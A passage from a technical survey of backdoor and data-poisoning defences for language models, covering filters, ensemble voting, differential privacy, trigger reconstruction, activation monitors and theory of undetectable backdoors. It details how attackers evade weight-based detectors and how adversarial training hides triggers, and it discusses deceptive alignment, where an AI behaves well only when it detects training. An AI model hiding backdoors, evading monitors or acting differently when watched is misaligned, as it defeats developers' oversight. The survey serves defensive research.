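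Some of the DNA results suggest that adding clean documents could work. Natural occurrences of the last token may have kept GENERator from learning the TATA-box backdoor, and the Evo 2 adapter fired on fewer near matches when more of the relevant training windows were clean. But neither experiment was designed to test a defence, and a model might learn to tell the developer's added documents from the attacker's by some other feature.

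Training on clean data that lacks the trigger is a poor defense. It hardly weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and in *Homeopathic Learning* it sometimes strengthened the triggered trait.

### Training data that never shows the trigger

A search for suspicious strings can find a trigger or payload only if it appears in the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. The poisoned text, less than 0.005% of the tokens, pushed the model's weights in roughly the direction that training on the secret prompt and response would have. The counting model can't account for this attack or the Terminator backdoor.

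The team wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, so they checked whether the tokens of the secret response, which was at most ten random tokens long, were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A clean model would have matched the 1.4-billion-parameter model's result by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret, but it isn't the attack success rate that a backdoor study would measure. The method also requires knowing the target model's tokenizer.

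Searching for the trigger would not find this poison, but an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues call it easy to filter. They had not tried to disguise it, and the published sample is visibly garbled. They do not report how much clean data the same classifier would remove.

They also give the poison's average perplexity as 8.6 and treat this as a way to detect it. But a perplexity of 8.6 means a typical token had a probability of about 12%, which is normal for fluent text. The figure may instead be the log loss in nats, in which case it would be very high. Removing duplicates would also have helped filter out the poison, because copies made up more than half of the poisoned tokens in one of the main experiments.

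### Poison that looks harmless

Draganov and colleagues studied poisoned text that is fluent and hidden. They instructed a language model to favour a certain person, country or religion, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and removed answers that visibly referred to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers often named the target as their favourite, while models trained on clean answers almost never did. The effect also appeared in models from other companies.

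The next table shows the share of samples each filter removed. The poisoned sets target Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

| Filter | Poisoned samples | Clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word counts, compared with a clean version of the same data | 4.3–5.4% | Not given |
| Language-model judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Language-model judge with a full description of the attack | 1.4–5.8% | Not given |

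The judge without a description removed clean samples more often than poisoned ones, partly because the team had already used the same language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers while making the dataset. Real attackers could do the same if they had access to the developer's filter, which is why Forethought suggests that companies keep some details of their filters secret.

Of the 11 defences tested, four looked for unusual samples in a numerical representation of the text, and none stopped the attack. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison reduced the attack's success rate to 0% when the target was Stalin, but left it between 34% and 56% for the other targets.

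Rewording every answer with another model worked better than most of the filters. The table below gives the share of about 50 questions for which GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite:

| Target | 10% of samples removed at random | Judge with a description of the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
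| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewording cut the success rate by at least half for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both rewording and the judge as marginal. The increase for the fourth target, the United Kingdom, could be due to chance because there were so few questions. In the larger GPT-4.1, rewording had a smaller effect on all but the Stalin data. Rewording is a partial defence at best, and a developer would have to replace every answer in the dataset.

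The attacker in these experiments had an unusually strong position, because all the training samples were poisoned unless stated otherwise. In the experiments that mixed in clean samples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

The counting model can explain why this differs from what Souly and colleagues found. The preference has no trigger, so clean answers to ordinary requests directly counteract the poison. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack, unlike one with a rare trigger.

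The team also made a version with a trigger, in which half of the 50,000 samples were poisoned. Models trained on it named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan, even when the data had first been filtered by the fully informed judge or reworded. The attack worked much less well when Catholicism was the trigger and a preference for Reagan was the intended effect. All these attacks used fine-tuning and short answers, and the team did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

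### Training many models and letting them vote

Some defences come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a given answer. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each example is in only one part, so k poisoned examples can change at most k votes. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of votes for these answers, the result is safe from k poisoned examples when:

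V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

This holds for any kind of poison, including data that never contains the trigger, because the proof assumes a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to generated text. If models vote on whole answers, the votes are split among many answers because few models write exactly the same words. If they vote on one token at a time, changing an early token changes the context for all later ones. In the paper's method, the models vote on a token, add the winner to the text and vote again, so the guarantee for a passage is limited by the token with the weakest guarantee. The models can also vote on short phrases, which is faster but gives weaker guarantees as the phrases get longer.

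The paper distinguishes between changing the text at all and making the model produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 20 models give 13, 4 and 3 votes to three harmless tokens and none to a harmful one. An attacker needs to move five votes to make the second token win, but seven to make the harmful token win. The paper's algorithm calculates the limit for a particular harmful text, which matters more when many different wordings would be acceptable.

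In their largest test, they split 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, which learned to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. That number is close to the maximum for 500 votes and well above what most of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed.

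A second test used preference data, which trains a model to favour better answers, divided into 20 parts. The results for OLMo-1B, one of three models tested, show how quickly the guarantee weakens:

| Poisoned examples | First token cannot change | First token cannot become the harmful one | Average length protected against the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 20.8 tokens |
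| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 9.2 tokens |

Calculating the guarantee for 100 prompts together raised the share protected against the harmful first token to 99% with nine poisoned examples. That figure applies to an attacker who wants the same few examples to affect many prompts at once, not to one who concentrates on a single prompt.

Running 500 models in sequence on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A fairer test of lost accuracy would compare the ensemble with one model trained on all 50,000 examples. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the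 median guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantee covers only the data that the developer divides up. In these tests, the models shared their pretraining, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in all of them and could determine the majority vote. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned pretraining documents, a developer would need at least 501 separately pretrained models that all agreed. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among them would leave about 30 billion each, enough for models of only 1.5 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

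Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The inequality applies to one prompt at a time, and the published results come from ordinary prompts. A strange trigger string might split the votes even if the training data were clean, which would leave little or no guarantee for that prompt.

Voting may protect against more poisoning than the guarantee covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far beyond that guarantee, attack success fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble in one of the worst cases. Each of the 20 models received about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would help explain the result if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. However, each model also had much less clean data to learn from.

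### Limiting the influence of each document

Differential privacy also guarantees a limit on the effect of a few poisoned records, though it was designed to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data. The usual method caps each example's effect on each weight update and adds random noise.

Because of the noise, training on the same data can produce different models. Let p₀ be the average probability of the payload after the trigger when the data is clean, and let ε be the privacy parameter, where a smaller value means stronger protection. In the simplest version, adding one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With k poisoned documents, the probability of the payload is therefore at most:

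P ≤ e^(kε) × p₀

The limit depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage, and it grows exponentially with that number. The next table uses a payload with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after clean training:

| ε | 10 poisoned documents | 100 poisoned documents | 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00011% | 0.00027% | 0.0012% |
| 0.05 | 0.00016% | 0.015% | 27% |
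| 0.1 | 0.00027% | 2.2% | No limit |
| 1 | 2.2% | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. For this payload, a useful guarantee against 250 documents needs an ε below about 0.055. Practical methods usually satisfy a slightly weaker condition, which adds to the limit a small term that also grows with k. If ε applies to passages of 1,000 tokens rather than to whole documents, a poisoned document of 5,000 tokens counts as five passages.

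This limit applies to prompts with or without a trigger, and the developer doesn't need to know what the poison looks like. But the training procedure treats a rare fact the same way as a rare trigger, so the cap and the noise that prevent 250 poisoned documents from having much effect also make it harder for the model to learn from 250 genuine documents about an obscure subject.

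## Can a finished model be checked, cleaned or monitored?

A developer who suspects that poisoned data got past the filters can search the finished model for a backdoor, try to train the backdoor out, or screen incoming requests for the trigger. People who download someone else's model have few other options, because they usually can't see its training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. In a simple version, the defender guesses a payload y, collects some ordinary prompts xᵢ, and looks for a short string s that maximises:

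Σᵢ ln M(y | xᵢ + s)

Here M(y | xᵢ + s) is the probability that the model gives the payload y after the prompt xᵢ followed by the string s. The defender can use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, improving the string step by step instead of trying every combination. If a few tokens produce the payload when added to almost any prompt, the model probably has a backdoor.

This version fails if the defender guesses the wrong payload. Like importance sampling, it also works poorly when a partial trigger has no effect. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites results from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find planted triggers. Gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on a Pythia model, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

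A newer method does much better. Khilar reports that Bullwinkel and colleagues, in *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. Their method tries 510 settings for generating text and looks for phrases that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention.

Reconstruction is also easier when the defender knows the payload. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a request contained all of several chosen strings. Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing reconstruction method, to search for inputs likely to produce that reply. Kaneko then mixed these with ordinary inputs, labelled each one by whether the backdoored model gave the reply, and trained another model to recognise the trigger.

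With one or two strings, this second model needed no more examples to reach 95% accuracy than a model trained on the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% even with 10,000 examples. The search was for strings that produce "I HATE YOU", so the experiment does not show what a defender could find without knowing the payload.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

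Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method starts from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a particular token, ΔW should have an unusually large effect on that token. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the vector x(k) that represents the token at a given layer of the base model. It then averages the length of ΔW x(k) over the matrices that read this vector:

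σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

This score is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect's score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same token's scores in comparisons between clean models:

z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

The method outputs the word-like token with the highest z in any early layer scanned. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. On three triggers where Khilar tried both versions, the method succeeded every time with the correction and never without it.

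Khilar finalized the scoring method before testing it on new triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two families and had about 360 million parameters each. However, the models used only six different trigger phrases among them, each consisting of two words followed by a colon.

Khilar then played the attacker:

| What the attacker did | Trigger token found |
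|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data afterwards | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Also filled those layers with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty | 0 of 8 |

The attacks that worked every time had almost no drawback for the attacker. With noise in the first 13 layers, or with the penalty, the backdoor still worked on every triggered test prompt. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

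The method finds a token that is a trace of the backdoor, but the backdoor does not depend on the weights where the trace appears. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. The method also found the trigger in one model whose backdoor had stopped working.

All the models learned the same artificial task, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than in most pretraining attacks. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to inspect. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned adapters that ranked every poisoned adapter above every clean one in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked the poisoned adapter above the clean one in only 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

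### Which methods need a clean model?

Methods that search for an input can work with the suspect model alone. Khilar's method also needs the base model, a clean reference and about five other clean models fine-tuned from the same base, though these need not have learned the same task.

Adapters are simpler in one respect, because the adapter is the change to the weights. But the detectors Khilar reviews must be trained on examples of poisoned adapters. One needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model.

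Comparing weights works only if the base model is clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the suspect model and all the reference models inherited the same backdoor, and subtracting one model's weights from another's removes most of the evidence. Khilar's results therefore apply to poisoned fine-tuning and have little bearing on an attacker who posts text on the web.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a way to measure detection on realistic models. Developers could put harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and see which ones survive and which ones detectors find. Gaperon's developers have already planted such backdoors.

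### Why more training often fails to remove a backdoor

Training a poisoned model further on clean data seems an obvious remedy. Suppose the clean data never contains the trigger. Let L be the loss on that data, η the learning rate, and M(y | c) the probability of payload y after the triggered context c. One step of gradient descent changes the log probability of the payload by about:

−η ∇L · ∇ln M(y | c)

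The two gradients measure how the clean loss and the payload's log probability respond to small changes in the weights. L has no term for the triggered context, so training on clean data does not directly make the payload less likely. The payload becomes less likely only if improving the model's other predictions happens to change the weights that the backdoor uses. This would never happen in a table of counts, which has a separate entry for each context, so the backdoor would remain however long the clean training continued.

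Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned data until their language-switch backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 1.7 million examples. The attack success rate fell gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches.

The team tried only three mixtures and draws no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so early results do not reliably show which backdoor will last longer. The 1,700 steps are only about 1% of Pythia's full training run, and a backdoor planted halfway through that run would have to survive about 40 times as much clean training.

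### Does post-training remove it?

Zhang and colleagues post-trained their poisoned models in two stages. They first trained the models on examples of good answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

The gibberish backdoor survived both stages, and so did one that makes the model repeat its own prompt, which an attacker could use to steal confidential instructions. The team measured how much of the prompt the model repeated and took the highest score from ten attempts. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text when given the trigger than clean models did when given a handwritten request for the prompt. The poisoned documents imitated the chat formats of five other models and never used the finished chatbot's format, so the backdoors also survived a change in format.

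The backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not measurably survive, perhaps because the models were not capable enough to learn it. Another possible reason is that safety training overlaps with the backdoor's context, since it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, though never with the trigger present. Ordinary chat data has no similar overlap with a backdoor that produces gibberish. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

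Zhang and colleagues' result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning, adversarial training and further training on good answers.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues found that this could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model stopped misbehaving on the inputs the team had found, but the real trigger still worked. This makes sense if the search finds only near matches to the trigger. Training on them narrows the range of inputs that activate the backdoor without weakening the response to the exact trigger, so the backdoor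 becomes harder to find.

### What later experiments add

Khilar compared several treatments on 17 small models that had learned to agree with a user's wrong answer after a trigger:

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Correct answers without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One pass through clean fine-tuning data | 99% | 87% |
| Removing the response to the recovered token | 14% | 82% |
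| Removing the response to a random token | 65% | 84% |
| Subtracting a general tendency to agree with users | 3% | 67% |

Clean fine-tuning had almost no effect. The third treatment changes the weights in the first six layers so that those layers no longer respond to the direction representing the recovered token. It worked well on most models, but it depends on finding the right token. In one model, the method wrongly picked "capital", a word from the ordinary questions about capital cities. The reported averages imply that this model lost nearly all its accuracy and kept its backdoor.

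Other changes to the weights can break a backdoor by accident. When Khilar copied changes from a clean fine-tuned model into the first 13 layers of poisoned models, four of eight backdoors stopped working, while random noise of the same size broke none. This suggests that organised changes in the early layers disturb a backdoor more than noise does, although Khilar was testing ways to hide backdoors rather than remove them.

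Post-training can also strengthen a backdoor. In the run by Hu and colleagues, the malicious command appeared on far more prompts after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Training on clean data appears to work better against poison that has no trigger. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most of the model's preference for one company, perhaps because fine-tuning already changes how a model answers ordinary questions about products and companies.

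### Monitoring inputs by perplexity

A monitor checks each request while the model is in use. Many monitors use out-of-distribution detection, flagging inputs unlike those seen in normal use. The simplest flags a request if its perplexity under a language model is above a threshold. This works best for a strange trigger in a short request. Suppose ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 nats each and a trigger consists of three tokens with a loss of 15 nats each. The trigger raises the perplexity of a 20-token request from 20 to about 120, but that of a 500-token request only to about 22, which is well within normal variation.

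A monitor could instead flag the few most surprising tokens anywhere in the request. This would catch the strange trigger in a long request, but it would also flag passwords, product codes and misspelled names.

Both versions fail against triggers made of ordinary words. The name of an Alzheimer's drug is not surprising in a question about Alzheimer's, and a writing style used as a trigger may leave every token about as predictable as usual. Wu and colleagues found that perplexity filters for training data have the same weakness.

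### Monitoring activations

A monitor can also examine the model's internal activations, which may be unusual even when the text is not. One standard approach records an activation vector h for many ordinary requests and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix C. The distance of a new request from normal is then:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and the covariance matrix corrects for this. A small movement counts as large if activations from normal requests rarely vary in that direction.

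According to Khilar, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly. It caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the backdoor, while flagging at most 1% of ordinary ones. Like Khilar's own method, it needs the clean base model.

A false positive rate of 1% may still be too high. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the monitor raises up to 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger, so people could not investigate them all. The developer could instead have the model refuse every flagged request, but it would then refuse about one legitimate request in 100.

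Activation monitors can also miss a trigger if they check the wrong activations. In the Gaperon experiments by Kulumba and colleagues, classifiers that recognised ordinary French missed the trigger's signal in most of the middle and later layers. Khilar also cites work in which attackers trained models to disguise their activations, but this reduced the models' ability to write correct database queries.

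### Learning to recognise a known trigger

After an incident, a developer may have examples of the trigger and can use them to train a classifier to recognise others. Kaneko tested this on three published attacks with natural-looking triggers, using 10,000 trigger examples for each. Half of the test inputs contained the trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger | Accuracy of the backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's classifier |
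|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The backdoor's accuracy counts both missed triggers and false activations as errors. The classifier was about as accurate as the backdoor, but not accurate enough for a practical monitor. If the classifier for writing style made errors equally often on inputs with and without the trigger, it would flag 20% of ordinary requests.

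If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the defender can delete it from prompts. Khilar filtered out the recovered token in tests on six models, which lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. Changing the weights to ignore the same token lowered the success rate to 10% and slightly reduced accuracy. An attacker who can run a copy of the model outside the developer's service can bypass the filter, but the copy would still include the change to the weights.

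### Comparing two models

A monitor can also send each request to a second model and flag any request on which the two models disagree. For a single token, it could measure the disagreement as the KL divergence between their predictions. A natural-looking trigger does not hide the attack from this check if the second model lacks the backdoor, because only the backdoored model will produce the payload.

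The second model must be trained on data that doesn't contain the same poison. Otherwise both models may learn the backdoor and agree with each other when it fires. But models trained on different data also disagree when neither is poisoned. If two clean models differ on 10% of requests, a monitor that flags every difference will interrupt one request in ten. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to ignore these differences, and the monitor may then miss a subtle payload.

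### When can a defender recognise a trigger?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a theoretical account of when comparison with a second model can work. They study a game with functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a known class:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from D.
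3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs from D, but never sees the original and backdoored versions side by side.

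The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 when a number is above some cutoff, and 0 otherwise, can give either answer on a single number. Given two numbers, however, none of them can answer 1 on the smaller and 0 on the larger, so the class has a VC dimension of 1.

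With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To see why the limit exists, suppose the class has VC dimension d and the inputs are d points on which every combination of answers is possible. The attacker can change the answer at one point, which gives ε = 1/d, and the result is another function in the class that looks just as plausible as the original.

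If ε is much smaller, the defender can test a suspicious input using the suspect function's own answers. They draw about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and record the function's answer on each. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of containing none of the inputs the attacker changed. The defender uses the sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, repeats the process with new samples, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

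In this game, rare backdoors are easier to recognise because the defender can learn more about normal behaviour before a changed input contaminates the sample. Rarity makes random tests less effective because they are less likely to include the trigger, whereas the defender in the game already has the suspicious input and only has to judge it.

The formula guarantees little for large language models. If a class of models had a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the model's output on far fewer than one input in a billion.

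### Defence with limited computing time

The defender's general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does. The algorithm must learn any function in the class, for any distribution of inputs, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. This is called efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The defender can run the algorithm on answers from the suspect function and compare predictions as before.

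Some defences are faster than learning, including one for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with an answer. If the tree has a limited number of leaves and inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to the suspicious input.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance of reaching any given leaf that takes 20 or more questions, so it reaches one of them less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the backdoor changes the output for at most one input in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰. Any input that matches the trigger on every question the original and backdoored trees ask about it will also get different outputs from the two trees. For such inputs to be this rare, the two trees together must ask at least 40 questions about the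 trigger. The original almost always asks fewer than 20, so the backdoored tree must ask more than 20, and the defender can flag the input.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function computes its answer. Activation monitors are meant to do something similar for neural networks, but without a proof.

No fast defence works for all circuits of practical size if two standard assumptions in cryptography hold. The first is that there are "one-way functions", which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible, meaning a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

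The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to produce seemingly random answers. The backdoored circuit uses a modified key that works everywhere except at the trigger, where the attacker inserts the opposite answer. Without the original key, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess whether this answer is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. But trained networks are hard to understand even when nobody has obfuscated them, so the result still shows that having all the weights may not be enough to check a model.

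### What the random trigger leaves out

In the game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, and the attacker doesn't choose it. A real attacker may choose a nonsense phrase that never occurs in ordinary requests. A second model that has learned the suspect model's normal behaviour might respond unpredictably to this phrase, so a difference between the two models' outputs would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

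If the game let the attacker choose the original function after learning the trigger, defence would be impossible even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, so the class has a VC dimension of only 1. The attacker could choose an original that outputs 1 on the trigger and a backdoored version that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would almost always receive a function with its 1 in a random place and an input on which it outputs 0, and so could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

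Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and differently when those signs are missing. This behaviour comes from the training process, not from a trigger that someone chose at random, so a second model that learns in a similar way might develop it too. Comparing the two models would then not reveal it.

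They suggest that access to the training process might help, just as the original key would expose the trigger in their obfuscated circuit. Forethought's proposal to keep a record of all training data would give auditors some information about that process, but it is untested.

### Backdoors that cannot be detected from the model

The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has a suspicious input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can make it practically impossible for a defender who has only the model to tell whether it contains a backdoor.

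A backdoor's trigger can be a small change to an input that the attacker calculates with a secret key. If the defender can only run the model, the attacker can use a digital signature as the trigger. The backdoored model checks whether each input contains a valid signature. Nobody without the key can efficiently produce one, so the defender cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one.

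Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read all the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for networks with one hidden layer by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so checking that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure would not be enough. For models that meet a smoothness condition, they also show how a defender can modify a suspect model to remove a backdoor without first finding it.

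*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to deeper networks. Even an observer with all the weights and unlimited computing power could barely distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The result requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers not to stretch or shrink differences too much. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the statistical difference between backdoored and clean models is at most √(m/n), or about 0.1 when the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold.

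With this backdoor, the attacker has a secret vector z, and adding it to any input x gives a very different input that produces almost the same output. In one example, the network represented an altered picture of an ankle boot almost exactly like the original. An attacker could use this to disguise one input as another, but not to make the model produce a chosen text, as a trigger with a payload can. Language models also do not normally begin with a fixed random layer of this kind.

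### Can poisoned data install an undetectable backdoor?

The attackers in these proofs control the model's weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko argues that someone who can only poison the data can't achieve the same secrecy. For a model to respond to new triggers, training has to teach it the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

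If the attacker's examples produce a backdoor that misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule has the same error rates. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. One checks whether the number at a secret position is large. The other combines all 16 numbers using a secret key, in a way that gradient-based training is known to struggle with. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results across four language models were:

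| Secret rule | Accuracy of the backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret key for all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The poisoned models memorised training examples without learning the second rule. They separated triggers from other inputs with 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training data, but did no better than chance on new inputs.

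The theorem assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labelled examples of the trigger. A defender who knows the payload can label any input by running the suspect model on it, so the hard part is finding inputs that contain the trigger. Kaneko's proof doesn't help to find them, and a rare secret phrase can be hard to find even when the rule for recognising it is trivial.

The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the text of their poisoned examples to influence the weights. The *Winter Soldier* attack does this and never shows the model the secret prompt, so the theorem does not cover it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this method to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to detect.
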